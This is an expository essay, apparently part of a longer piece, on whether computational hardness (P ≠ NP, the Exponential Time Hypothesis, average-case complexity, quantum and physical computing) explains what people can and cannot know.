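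The new algorithms are consistent with this, because the fraction in their exponent shrinks more slowly than any power of n. For the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network drawn without crossing lines, ETH ruled out every algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out nearly as much, namely exponents of the form n^(1/2−ε).

Other conclusions drawn from ETH did turn out to be false. Cluster Editing is the problem of adding or deleting at most k links to turn a network into separate groups, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it. ETH implied that no algorithm could solve it in time subexponential in k, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now gives one. The algorithm gets its subexponential running time from the new algorithms for 3-SAT, so it will not help anyone sort real data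 into groups.

These events count against reading asymptotic claims of easiness or hardness as facts about people. A proof that a problem has a faster algorithm may leave everyone exactly as able to solve it as before, and a proof of P = NP could do the same. ETH is false, yet people still fail to solve certain formulas with thousands of variables, so ETH cannot have been the reason they failed. Anyone who cited ETH to explain the failure was wrong about the cause, though the formulas were indeed difficult. An explanation that cites P ≠ NP could be wrong in the same way, and the refutation of ETH may also be a reason to be less confident that P ≠ NP.

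People can also come to solve larger problems without any change in what is known about asymptotic running times. In 2026 people factored the 260-digit RSA number without a polynomial-time method. What people can find out depends on how long the best available method takes at the sizes they face, and the refutation of ETH did not change those times.

One reply is that useful algorithms will follow once people understand the ideas. Aaronson took this view earlier in October about OpenAI's first large release, which included an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting signals into frequencies. Its running time replaces the log n in the usual n log n with log n raised to a power very slightly below one. On an input of 2^50 numbers, that saves less than one part in a billion even if the constant factors are equal. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use the algorithm soon,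 but he thought people who harp on this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. He expected mathematicians who grasped the new ideas to find other uses for them.

That may well happen with 3-SAT. John D. Cook reported that Shiva Kintali had posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of its release, and Majdoddin's improvements appeared within four days. But Majdoddin's lower limit means that a usable algorithm would need a different design, not just better constants. A different design might also extend what people can solve, but that would depend on its running time on formulas of ordinary size, not on its asymptotic bound.

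### In principle and in practice

Philosophers of mathematics debated the difference between "possible in principle" and "possible in practice" before complexity theory existed. Paul Bernays asked in 1935 whether anyone could write 67^(257^729) as an ordinary numeral. In 1955, David van Dantzig published a paper called "Is 10^(10^10) a Finite Number?"

The question is most pressing for constructivists, who hold that a mathematical statement gets its meaning from the constructions and proofs that people could carry out. Most of them mean what people could carry out in principle, with unlimited time and paper. Strict finitists reply that this idealisation is unjustified, and that only what people can do in practice counts.

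According to a well-known story, the logician Harvey Friedman pressed the strict finitist Alexander Yessenin-Volpin to say where the numbers stop. Friedman asked whether 2^1 was real, then 2^2, then 2^3, and so on. Yessenin-Volpin said yes every time but took longer with each answer, and was prepared to take 2^100 times as long over 2^100 as over 2^1. He would never reject a number, but once the numbers were large enough, nobody could wait for his answer.

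Michael Dummett's "Wang's Paradox" (1975) attacks strict finitism using a paradox he credits to the logician Hao Wang. The number 0 is small, and if n is small, so is n + 1. Therefore every number is small. Dummett argued that the strict finitist's numbers behave in the same way. Anyone who can write out the numeral for n can write out the one for n + 1, yet some numerals are too long for anyone to write out. He compared these numbers to the heartbeats of a childhood. After each heartbeat in your childhood, you were still a child when the next one came, but your childhood did not contain ten billion heartbeats. Dummett concluded that reasoning with such vague notions leads to contradiction, and that strict finitism is therefore incoherent. Crispin Wright defended its coherence in "Strict Finitism" (1982).

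The finite-instance objection faces the same difficulty as strict finitism if its supporters apply the practical standard consistently. They would have to say which finite tables people can build, and any exact limit would be arbitrary, since someone who can store a table can store one more entry. If the standard is instead what people can do in principle, there is no limit on what they can find out about a bounded question.

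Rohit Parikh showed in "Existence and Feasibility in Arithmetic" (1971) that one can reason safely with a notion like the strict finitist's, as long as the proofs are short enough. Parikh added a predicate for "feasible" to ordinary arithmetic, with axioms that make 0 feasible, n + 1 feasible whenever n is, and some enormous number infeasible. The system is inconsistent, because one can count up from 0 to that number and so prove it feasible. But if the number is large enough, every proof of a contradiction is too long for anyone to write out, and shorter proofs never lead to a false result in ordinary arithmetic.

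The number has to be a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on, because short proofs can reach large numbers much faster than counting does. For example, if one can show that the product of two feasible numbers is always feasible, then starting from 10 and squaring 40 times shows that a number with about a trillion digits is feasible.

The same paper studied a weak form of arithmetic that cannot prove that 2^n exists for every n. Buss extended this line of work in 1986 by adding the smash function, which Cobham had used. In Buss's system, the functions that can be defined by formulas of a suitable kind and proved to have a value for every input are exactly those computable in polynomial time. This is further evidence that polynomial time is a natural class, since people reached it by asking which numbers a cautious mathematician should believe in. But it does not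 remove Aaronson's counterexamples, because these functions include some that take n^10000 steps.

In "Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites" (2018), Walter Dean uses weak systems of this kind to answer Dummett. They have "nonstandard" models, which contain all the ordinary numbers plus others larger than all of them. In such a model, the feasible numbers can form an initial stretch with no last member. Zero is feasible, the successor of each feasible number is feasible, and some numbers are not feasible. No contradiction follows, because no finite series of steps leads from 0 to an infeasible number. Dean proposes this as a general account of vague words that keeps classical logic and has no sharp boundaries. Dean's "Computational Complexity Theory and the Philosophy of Mathematics" (2019) treats feasibility as one of the traditional questions to which complexity theory can contribute.

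The Cobham–Edmonds thesis avoids Wang's paradox in a similar way. Under the thesis, multiplying a feasible running time by n leaves it feasible, which corresponds to the premise "if n is small, then n + 1 is small." Repeating this step makes even n^10000 count as feasible, but no finite number of steps leads from n to 2^n. Both approaches stay consistent by treating something very large as if it were infinite. P ≠ NP does not show which actual formulas people can solve, just as Dean's model does not show which actual numbers they can write out.

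Aaronson sees it as a strength that the distinction between polynomial and exponential growth falls between two others. The difference between n steps and 2n steps depends too much on the details of the technology, and the difference between finite and infinite ignores distinctions that matter to us, such as the one between finding a solution and checking it. Avoiding both faults is a good reason to use the polynomial-exponential distinction to compare kinds of question, as Aaronson does with multiplying and factoring, but it is not a reason to think that any particular factoring question is beyond us.

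Growth rates affect finite people directly when someone can choose the size of the problem. A person who encrypts a file with a 256-bit key instead of a 128-bit key does slightly more work, while an eavesdropper who tries every key has to try up to 2^256 keys instead of 2^128. If the eavesdropper gets a computer a thousand times faster, ten more bits cancel the gain. This assumes that the eavesdropper has no method much better than trying every key at the lengths people use, which P ≠ NP does not guarantee. Where the assumption holds, the person encrypting the file does not need to know exactly how much the eavesdropper can compute, because each additional bit adds far more to the eavesdropper's work than to their own.

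## Does worst-case hardness apply to the questions people ask?

P ≠ NP guarantees only that every fast method for an NP-complete problem fails on some instances, and those may be instances nobody has any reason to solve. Someone who encrypts a file can deliberately choose a random key from a range where every known attack is slow. People who want to know whether a chip design has a fault or how to route a fleet of vans rarely get to choose a hard instance, and wouldn't want to. Their problem is set by the chip or fleet they have. If the hard instances don't arise this way, P ≠ NP could be true without explaining why people can't answer any of the questions they actually ask.

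### What SAT solvers can and cannot do

The success of SAT solvers is the main evidence for this objection. Most modern solvers use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL). The program sets a variable, works out every other setting that this forces, and repeats until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it traces which settings were responsible, adds a new bracket that forbids that combination, and returns to an earlier point in the search. A single contradiction can rule out an enormous number of assignments. Chip makers routinely run these solvers on formulas with millions of variables, and many runs finish within minutes. Exhaustive search on a million variables would mean trying 2^1,000,000 assignments, a number with 301,030 digits.

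A well-known cartoon in Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook shows an employee telling the boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists couldn't find a fast method either. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that a proof of NP-completeness no longer justifies giving up, and that people should then start trying other approaches.

Solvers have much more trouble with some far smaller formulas. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used one to show that nobody can colour the numbers up to 7,825 with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. After simplification, it had only 3,745 variables. They split it into a million cases and ran 800 processors for two days, about four years of work for one processor. In 2017 Heule showed that 160 is the furthest one can colour the whole numbers with five colours so that no a, b and c of one colour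 satisfy a + b = c. With four colours, the limit is 44. The formula for five colours and 161 numbers needs about 800 variables, and the proof that it has no solution fills two petabytes, ten times as much as the earlier proof.

Random formulas can also be hard. A 3-SAT formula with randomly chosen brackets, about 4.27 per variable, is roughly as likely to be satisfiable as not. When it is unsatisfiable, solvers can take impractically long even with only several hundred variables. In the annual SAT Competition, solvers have 5,000 seconds per formula, and even the winner typically leaves about a quarter of the formulas unsolved. The organisers avoid formulas that are too easy, which raises that share.

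The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and nobody has a good replacement. In Computational Complexity's *Rethinking Heuristica* (2024), Fortnow recalls researchers suggesting that the hard problems are the ones people design to be hard, and asks how to express this mathematically. One reader replied that the difficulty is partly social. Small formulas that defeat every solver are easy to build, but programmers don't tune solvers for them, and engineers avoid such patterns when translating their own problems into formulas. Another reader pointed out that people seldom publish their solvers' failures. The published record therefore overstates how easy people's questions are, because it mostly covers questions somebody thought a solver could answer.

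In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new 3-SAT algorithms will ever beat CDCL, and asks what P = NP would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. A partial answer is that it could settle more mathematical problems. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the OpenAI model behind the October results solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would settle every remaining one that has a proof or disproof of manageable length, though nobody knows how many do.

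### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

These solvers fail on one family of tiny formulas, for a reason mathematicians fully understand. Suppose 11 pigeons have to fit into 10 holes, with no two sharing a hole. The formula for this has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. It has 11 brackets that each require one pigeon to be in some hole, and 550 that each forbid one pair of pigeons from sharing one hole. Anyone told the problem in words can see at once that the pigeons don't fit.

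CDCL solvers reason by *resolution*, a rule that combines "A or x" with "B or not x" to give "A or B". A refutation by resolution ends in an empty bracket, which no assignment can satisfy. Every bracket that a CDCL solver learns follows from earlier ones by resolution, so a run that finds a formula unsatisfiable contains a resolution refutation and must take at least as many steps as the shortest one. In "The Intractability of Resolution" (1985), Armin Haken proved that every resolution refutation for n + 1 pigeons and n holes has at least c^n steps, for some fixed c greater than 1. This bound holds however the solver chooses which variable to set next. Without special techniques, solvers that can handle a million variables fail at fewer than 20 pigeons.

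People succeed because they count, and brackets joined by resolution are a very clumsy way to express counting. Programs can count too, by treating each variable as 1 if true and 0 if false. Each pigeon's variables add up to at least 1, so all the variables together add up to at least n + 1. Each hole's variables add up to at most 1, so the same total is at most n, which is a contradiction. In 1987 William Cook, Collette Coullard and György Turán showed that a proof system that works with such inequalities refutes the pigeonhole formulas in a polynomial number of steps. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that resolution can do the same if it is allowed to introduce new variables as abbreviations.

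Haken's theorem is therefore about one method of proof, resolution. *Proof complexity* is the study of how long proofs must be in different systems. Proving that NP ≠ coNP would require showing for every possible proof system what Haken showed for resolution, that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short refutations in that system.

The pigeonhole case gives no reason to think that human insight escapes computational hardness, because a program that counts does as well as a person. The word "pigeons" also helps the person by revealing the structure of the problem. Few people would notice that structure if they received the 561 brackets in random order with numbered variables.

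### When a small feature holds all the difficulty

Parameterised complexity, which Rod Downey and Michael Fellows developed from around 1990, makes one kind of helpful structure precise. It measures running time by the input length n and some other feature, k. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × n^c steps, where c is a constant and only f may grow exponentially. Suppose a manager wants to transfer at most k people so that at least one person in every two-person feud leaves. This problem is NP-complete in general. But the manager can pick any feud, try transferring each of the two people in turn, and repeat with the feuds that remain. This gives at most 2^k sequences of choices. For a million feuds and k = 20, the method takes about two trillion steps, or two seconds at a trillion steps a second. Testing every group of 20 among a million employees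 would mean checking about 4 × 10^101 groups.

Some industrial formulas have a similar structure. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described a planning formula with 6,783 variables in which, once the right 12 are set, simple forced steps settle the rest. Those 12 variables have only 4,096 possible settings, but the solver still has to find them, and researchers can't fully explain why solvers do so well.

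A small k does not always help. The obvious way to find k people who are all friends among n people takes about n^k steps, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm could do much better. The refutation of the hypothesis removes that argument, but Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that it does not show that a much better algorithm exists.

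### Five possible worlds

Someone who thinks hardness does explain ordinary ignorance can answer the objection by relying on *average-case* instead of worst-case hardness. A problem is hard on average if some efficient program can generate random instances and no polynomial-time algorithm solves the typical ones. The assumption that NP contains such problems is, as far as anyone knows, stronger than P ≠ NP. In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, each consistent with what mathematicians had proved.

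| World | What is true in it | What an inquirer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP | Any answer with a short certificate |
| Heuristica | P ≠ NP, but every NP problem is easy on average | Nearly all such answers, if the question came from a quick process |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | How a quick process will behave, from examples of its behaviour, but not the answers to many typical questions |
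| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Not the answers that a puzzle-setter has hidden, unless the setter shares them |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Not even a secret that two strangers agree on in public |

The table assumes, as Impagliazzo did, that people know the algorithms that exist and that polynomial time is fast enough in practice.

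Impagliazzo compares the worlds through a story about Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy instantly added the numbers from 1 to 100. His teacher, Professor Grouse, wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can then show to the class. In Algorithmica, Grouse can't succeed, because Gauss can turn any way of checking an answer into a way of finding it.

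In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding them is hard. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day, and a year to find one that Gauss can't solve in a month. This looks almost as good for inquirers as Algorithmica, but Impagliazzo notices a catch for anyone whose questions grow out of earlier answers. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as arriving at it, including the time spent on earlier problems. If the first problem takes an hour to think up, it takes two hours to solve. The second has then taken three hours to reach, so it takes six to solve, for a total of nine. Each further problem triples the total, so ten problems take almost seven years and 20 take about 400,000. In Heuristica, therefore, one-off questions could be easy while a long chain of research was infeasible.

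Impagliazzo calls Pessiland "the worst of all possible worlds". Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. This is because Pessiland has no one-way functions, so Gauss can typically invert any function Grouse can compute. Suppose Grouse had a program that turned random bits into a hard puzzle together with its solution. Gauss could invert the function from the random bits to the puzzle alone, recover bits that produce the puzzle, run Grouse's program on them, and read off a solution. So a source of hard puzzles with known solutions requires a one-way function. Conversely, a one-way function f provides such a source, because Grouse can pick a random x, announce f(x), and ask for an input that gives that output.

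Who knows the answers to hard puzzles would therefore depend on which world we live in. In Pessiland, nobody knows the answers to typical hard puzzles. In Minicrypt, Grouse can know an answer that Gauss can't find, and can prove it by revealing the answer afterwards. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil could choose a problem together by talking in front of the whole class, and only those two would know the solution. Pessiland may allow slightly more secrecy than the table suggests, since some quantum cryptography may be possible without one-way functions, as *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes.

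### What a claim about typical ignorance has to assume

Public-key cryptography implies one-way functions, one-way functions imply average-case hardness, and average-case hardness implies P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved any of the converses, so philosophers who explain ignorance by computational hardness must match the assumption to the claim. The claim that no method quickly answers every question of some form requires only P ≠ NP, if the questions form an NP-complete problem. The claim that people usually can't answer such questions requires average-case hardness. The claim that one person can know an answer nobody else could find in time requires one-way functions. The results about rules that no fast learner can find in any form also require one-way functions.

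P ≠ NP alone reveals very little about how hard typical questions are. A theorem that Mitsunori Ogihara and Osamu Watanabe proved in 1991 implies that, if P ≠ NP, then for every fixed k, any polynomial-time program for SAT gets more than n^k formulas wrong at infinitely many lengths n. Those mistakes can still be a tiny fraction of all inputs. For inputs of 10,000 bits, n^100 is 10^400, while there are about 10^3010 strings of that length. A program with 10^400 mistakes would be wrong about only one string in 10^2610, and those might be formulas that nobody would ever want to solve.

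*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result, by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma, that applies to one method at a time. If NP-complete problems have no fast randomised algorithm, then for each fast algorithm there is an efficient way to generate questions on which it often fails. An opponent could therefore exploit the failures of any single fast method for SAT. But different methods may fail on different questions, and the theorem does not provide one source of questions on which every fast method often fails.

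Even if a problem is hard on average over one distribution of inputs, people's questions may come from a different distribution. Impagliazzo acknowledged that the inputs people meet in practice are often difficult to characterise. Fortnow noted in a 2024 post that people seem to live in Heuristica, since they solve so many NP problems in practice, and in Cryptomania, since their cryptography works. By definition they can't live in both, because NP problems are easy on average in Heuristica, while secure cryptography requires problems that are hard on average. Fortnow concludes that Heuristica, despite its name, does not describe how people solve real-world problems, and suggests that theorists may need a new world, perhaps "Practica".

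So even if the strongest of these assumptions is true, nearly every question people care about could be easy, except for what other people's encrypted messages say. Computational Complexity made the same point about P ≠ NP in December 2026: it could be true even if SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. To claim that a particular kind of question remains unanswered because it is hard, we need evidence about that kind of question, such as a result about a given method, like Haken's theorem, or a long record of skilled people failing to do better.

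### The gaps between the worlds in 2026

The results of autumn 2026 did not eliminate any of the worlds. The Unique Games theorem and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are both about worst cases. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web page of OpenAI's results from early October that Fortnow had Claude compile, lists 40 groups of results under theoretical computer science. None of their titles is about one-way functions or the step from worst-case to average-case hardness.

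Ruling out Heuristica requires proving that if every NP problem is easy on average, then every NP problem is easy in the worst case. Goldberg and colleagues, writing in October, treat an easier version as still open. It concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, which extends NP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for every", such as whether there is a smaller circuit that gives the same output as a given one for every input. The best result so far is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 proof that if all these problems are easy on average, then algorithms can solve them in the worst case in about 2^(n/log n) steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. For n = 1,000 that is roughly 2^100 steps instead of 2^1000, which is still far from polynomial. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't close the gap, because they don't speed up NP problems in general. Translating a problem such as the travelling salesman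 into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

But theorists now know exactly what a proof would have to achieve. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it within a given number of steps, t. A million digits of π have low complexity for a generous t, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity for every t. Suppose an algorithm must distinguish strings that a short program can print within t steps from strings that no short program can print even within some large power of t steps. Goldberg and colleagues proved that Heuristica can be ruled out for the polynomial hierarchy if and only if a fast algorithm for this task always yields one for a finer task, in which the second limit is only t plus a polynomial in the length of the string. (In both tasks, the programs may call an oracle for problems in the hierarchy.)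 They also constructed an oracle relative to which the first task is easy and the second is not, so no argument that works with every oracle can complete the proof.

The border between Heuristica and Pessiland is also unsettled. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) asks whether a fast way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity would make every NP problem easy on average, which is still unknown. If it would, then being able to recognise which data have a short description that can be expanded quickly would be enough to solve typical instances of every NP problem.

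## Would the limit apply to every possible knower?

Gauss is a person in Impagliazzo's story, but the five worlds describe what algorithms can do on ordinary computers. P ≠ NP by itself limits only those computers, so it limits what people can know only if they have no better way to find answers. A human mind, an unusual machine or a natural process might be a better way. For example, if a tank of soapy water could solve SAT, anyone could learn the answers by looking into it.

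### Human minds

A person who could quickly solve every instance of an NP-complete problem could also quickly factor enormous numbers, because factoring is in NP and so can be translated into any NP-complete problem, but nobody can do this. Aaronson points out that factoring is hard for both people and ordinary computers, and that computers are better at it. He sees no reason to believe that people solve NP-complete problems efficiently. It isn't even clear that an unaided person can solve every problem in P. Someone could work through the Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena test for primes with pencil and paper, but if the paper counts as part of the person's mind, it is hard to see why a laptop should not.

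The best-known argument that minds surpass computers relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem rather than running times. The theorem shows that a consistent system of formal rules that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can nevertheless see that their rules are consistent, so no computer that follows fixed rules can simulate them. Critics replied that mathematicians can be wrong about consistency, as Gottlob Frege was about his own system. A computer that can also make mistakes need not follow rules that anyone knows to be sound, and then the theorem does not apply to it.

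Aaronson's own objection is that a computer could talk exactly as a person does by using a finite table of every possible conversation. Penrose answered that such a machine would be right only by chance, without understanding. Aaronson thinks this answer gives up Penrose's original claim that people can pass some test that computers cannot. If we have to look inside the machine to see whether it understands, it no longer matters which functions computers can compute.

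Penrose could have argued instead that the table is far too large to build, and that any program that converses like a person needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. This claim is coherent, and the table is not a counterexample to it. But Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for it, and nobody is likely to prove it soon, since nobody can prove even P ≠ NP. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested a variant in which an efficient program exists but finding it would take exponential time.

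Even if minds were hard to simulate, they would probably not be good at SAT. Aaronson describes two ways minds could be hard to simulate but still not good at SAT. People's special talents, such as painting or writing poetry, might be unrelated to NP-complete problems, so a fast method for one would not help with the other. In that case, no polynomial-time program could recognise great poetry, because if one could, writing it would be an NP search problem. Or people might be faster than any computer on NP problems with meaningful large-scale patterns, though not on NP problems in general.

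In 2011 Aaronson gave two examples of such patterned searches, proving Fermat's Last Theorem and designing faster algorithms. Computers have since become very good at this kind of work. A Claude model found the 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that computers can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in about n^(9/4) steps, and in November, Aaronson reports, it released another showing that no method has a smaller exponent. People might still be better at detecting some other kind of pattern, but anyone who thinks so would need to say what kind it is and why no polynomial-time program could detect it. The pigeonhole formulas are not an example, because programs that count can solve them.

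### Soap films and fast spaceships

Aaronson's *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005) surveys proposals for solving NP-complete problems by physical means, including one that uses soap films. Finding the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points is NP-hard if the network may branch at new points. According to folklore, if you join two glass plates with pegs and dip them into soapy water, the film between the pegs forms the shortest network. In 2004 Bringsjord and Taylor argued that soap films solve an NP-hard problem quickly, that an ordinary computer can simulate the films with only a polynomial slowdown, and that P therefore equals NP.

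The weak premise is that the films find the shortest network. A film shrinks until no small change would make it shorter, but a large change still might. Between four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 12 centimetres by 10, a film can settle with its middle section parallel to the long sides, at a total length of about 29.3 centimetres, or parallel to the short sides, at about 30.8. The longer film would have to lengthen further before it could become the shorter one, so it stays as it is. Aaronson compares this to a rock stuck in a mountain crevice, which would have to roll up before it could roll down.

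Aaronson used glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap to test whether a soap film would find the shortest network connecting three to seven pegs. It usually did with three or four pegs, but often did not with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could give entirely different networks, and some films did not connect all the pegs. Some took around ten seconds to improve from a poor starting arrangement, even with only four or five pegs.

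Other systems that settle into low-energy states can also get stuck or take a long time. Proteins usually fold quickly and reliably, but Aaronson suggests this is because evolution selected ones that don't get stuck. If we designed a protein to represent a hard 3-SAT formula, we would have no reason to expect it to fold as well. *On the mathematical structure of quantum models of computation* (2020) notes that many physical systems can encode NP-hard problems in their lowest-energy states, and that nobody knows whether any physical process can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

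Adding more computers does not help much either. With 10^20 of them working in parallel, exhaustive search could handle only about 66 more variables in the same time.

Relativity seems more promising, because a fast traveller ages less than the people at home, but the trip would take too much energy. Suppose a computer on Earth needs 40 billion years to solve a 100-variable formula by exhaustive search, and you want to be away for only ten years of your own time. Time on Earth would have to pass four billion times faster than on your ship. Each kilogram of the ship would then need about 3.6 × 10^26 joules, nearly as much energy as the Sun gives off in a second, and each extra variable would double that. The fuel tank would eventually have to be so large that fuel from its far end would take exponential time to reach the engine.

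A computer that handled numbers with unlimited precision would do better. Schönhage showed in 1979 that if a machine could add, subtract, multiply, divide and round down such numbers in one step each, it could solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time. Such a machine seems physically impossible. According to the *holographic bound*, which rests on arguments about black holes, a region of space can contain no more than about 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre of its surface.

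### What quantum computers could search

Quantum computers are a more serious possibility. In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time method for factoring numbers on one, so a large enough quantum computer could read the messages that Eve could not. But factoring is probably not NP-complete, so this method would not let the computer solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

The memory of a quantum computer can be in a *superposition* of many possible contents, each with an *amplitude*, a number that can be negative. Reading the memory gives only one of the contents, with a probability equal to the square of the size of its amplitude. A quantum computer can test all 2^n assignments to a formula in one operation, but reading the result straight away gives a random assignment, which is no better than a guess. A useful algorithm has to increase the amplitude of the right answer before the memory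 is read.

In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do this. Suppose that one of four boxes contains a prize. The computer starts with an amplitude of 1/2 for each box, and then does two things:

1. It tests all the boxes at once, which changes the sign of the prize box's amplitude to −1/2 and leaves the others at 1/2.
2. It replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of the four, now 1/4. The prize box gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and each of the others gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

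Reading the memory now gives the prize box with certainty after a single test. With 2^n boxes, each amplitude starts at 1/2^(n/2), and each round adds only about twice that to the prize box's amplitude, so the search takes about 2^(n/2) rounds. For 100 variables, that is about 10^15 tests instead of 10^30, which at a trillion tests a second would take 19 minutes instead of 40 billion years. With 200 variables, the search would take 40 billion years again.

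Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* that no quantum method can do much better if all it can do is test boxes. The argument compares two runs of the same program, one with every box empty and one with a single prize. The parts of the superposition that test an empty box develop identically in both runs. Only the part that tests the prize box can make a difference, and nothing in the program indicates in advance which box should get a large amplitude. For a typical position of the prize, k tests separate the two runs by only about 2k/2^(n/2), so the program can't reliably tell them apart until k is close to 2^(n/2).

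Bennett and colleagues emphasise that this theorem does not show that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems. They treated the test as an oracle, so the program could not look inside it. But a program can read a formula's brackets, and Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT does so. Although it runs on an ordinary computer, its running time eventually falls below 2^(n/2), but only for formulas too long for anyone to store. So the bound for blind search is not a bound for SAT. A proof that quantum computers can't solve SAT in polynomial time would also prove P ≠ NP, because a quantum computer can run any ordinary program.

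Some quantum methods do use the structure of a formula. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed the *adiabatic algorithm*, which starts a system in a lowest-energy state that is easy to prepare, then slowly changes the forces on it until its lowest-energy state represents a solution. If the change is slow enough, the system stays in its lowest-energy state throughout, so it doesn't get stuck as a soap film can. Farhi's team reported polynomial running times, but only for simulations with about 20 variables or fewer. Wim van Dam, Michele Mosca and Umesh Vazirani then constructed 3-SAT formulas on which the standard version takes exponential time, though other versions might do better.

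There is some evidence that large quantum speedups require special structure. Shor's algorithm works because the factoring problem has a hidden repeating pattern. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers have no comparable advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof by a Claude model, described in its paper *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). Suppose a quantum computer answers such a question after consulting T bits of a long random string. An ordinary computer can nearly always predict the answer by repeatedly reading the bit that most influences it, until no remaining bit matters much. The theorem guarantees that the number of bits the ordinary computer must read is at most polynomial in T.

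This is still far from a proof about SAT. The theorem is about how many bits a computer reads, not how long it takes, and it applies only to yes-or-no questions. Aaronson points out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem on random data in 2022 where the quantum advantage is exponential. Most theorists still believe that quantum computers can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently, and *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) finds "no indication whatsoever" that they can.

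### Time travel

General relativity has solutions with *closed timelike curves*, paths through space and time that lead back to their starting point. Nobody knows whether such paths exist. If they did, it seems you could run a computer for as long as necessary and send the answer back to the moment you started. But if the computation takes 10^1000 years, Aaronson and Watrous (2008) argue in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, it is not clear why receiving the answer early makes it feasible. They therefore allow only polynomial-time computations inside the loop, and ask what the loop adds to them.

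Their answer uses David Deutsch's proposal that whatever comes out of a loop in time must match what went in. Deutsch used probabilities to make this possible even when you go back and kill your grandfather, which would otherwise mean you were never born to do it. If you are born with probability 1/2, you kill your grandfather with probability 1/2, so you are born with probability 1/2.

A machine that could send its output back in time could solve SAT if history had to be consistent. The assignments to a formula with n variables are numbered from 0 to 2^n − 1, and the machine takes one of them and checks it. If the assignment satisfies the formula, the machine outputs it unchanged. Otherwise it outputs the next number, going back to 0 after the last. The output then goes back in time to become the input, so the two must be the same. The machine always changes an assignment that fails, so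 if the formula is satisfiable, the input must be a satisfying assignment. The machine therefore finds a satisfying assignment by checking only one.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the only consistent possibility is that all the assignments are equally likely. The user gets a random one and finds that it fails. A user who trusts the machine can then conclude that no assignment works, even though there may be no short certificate of that fact.

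Aaronson and Watrous proved that with such a loop, ordinary and quantum computers could both solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. To solve one, the machine in the loop performs a single step of a long computation and keeps one extra bit. After the last step, it sets the bit to the answer and returns to the beginning. The only consistent history is an equal mixture of all the stages of the computation, with the extra bit holding the right answer at every stage.

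Even time travellers would face limits. An ordinary computer with polynomial memory can work out the output of any such time loop, though it may take exponential time. So no such loop could solve an undecidable problem, such as Hilbert's.

### A law of physics?

None of these proposals gives anyone a way to solve NP-complete problems. In 2005 Aaronson suggested that the infeasibility of solving these problems might eventually count as a principle of physics, like the ban on faster-than-light signals. He thought this should depend on whether good evidence supports the principle and whether it would rule out any new theories.

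The evidence is that schemes fail for reasons unrelated to computing. The spaceship fails because of the energy it needs, and blind quantum search fails because quantum mechanics is linear, meaning each part of a superposition develops independently of the others. The principle would also rule out some things that are not obviously impossible, including closed timelike curves, unlimited precision and even a tiny nonlinear correction to quantum mechanics.

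Physicists now use the principle in this way. *Semiclassical Gravity Efficiently Solves NP-Complete Problems* (Fox, Karamchedu and Mygdalas, 2026) considers a theory in which matter obeys quantum mechanics but gravity does not. There, a particle in a superposition of two places attracts itself, which makes its behaviour nonlinear. A quantum computer can test all the assignments of n variables and store the result in one particle, whose state differs by an angle of only about 2^(−n) depending on whether a solution exists. Linear operations never change that angle, so with these alone nobody could detect the difference in a reasonable time. A nonlinear operation can widen it. If each use widened it by 10%, about 730 uses would be enough for 100 variables.

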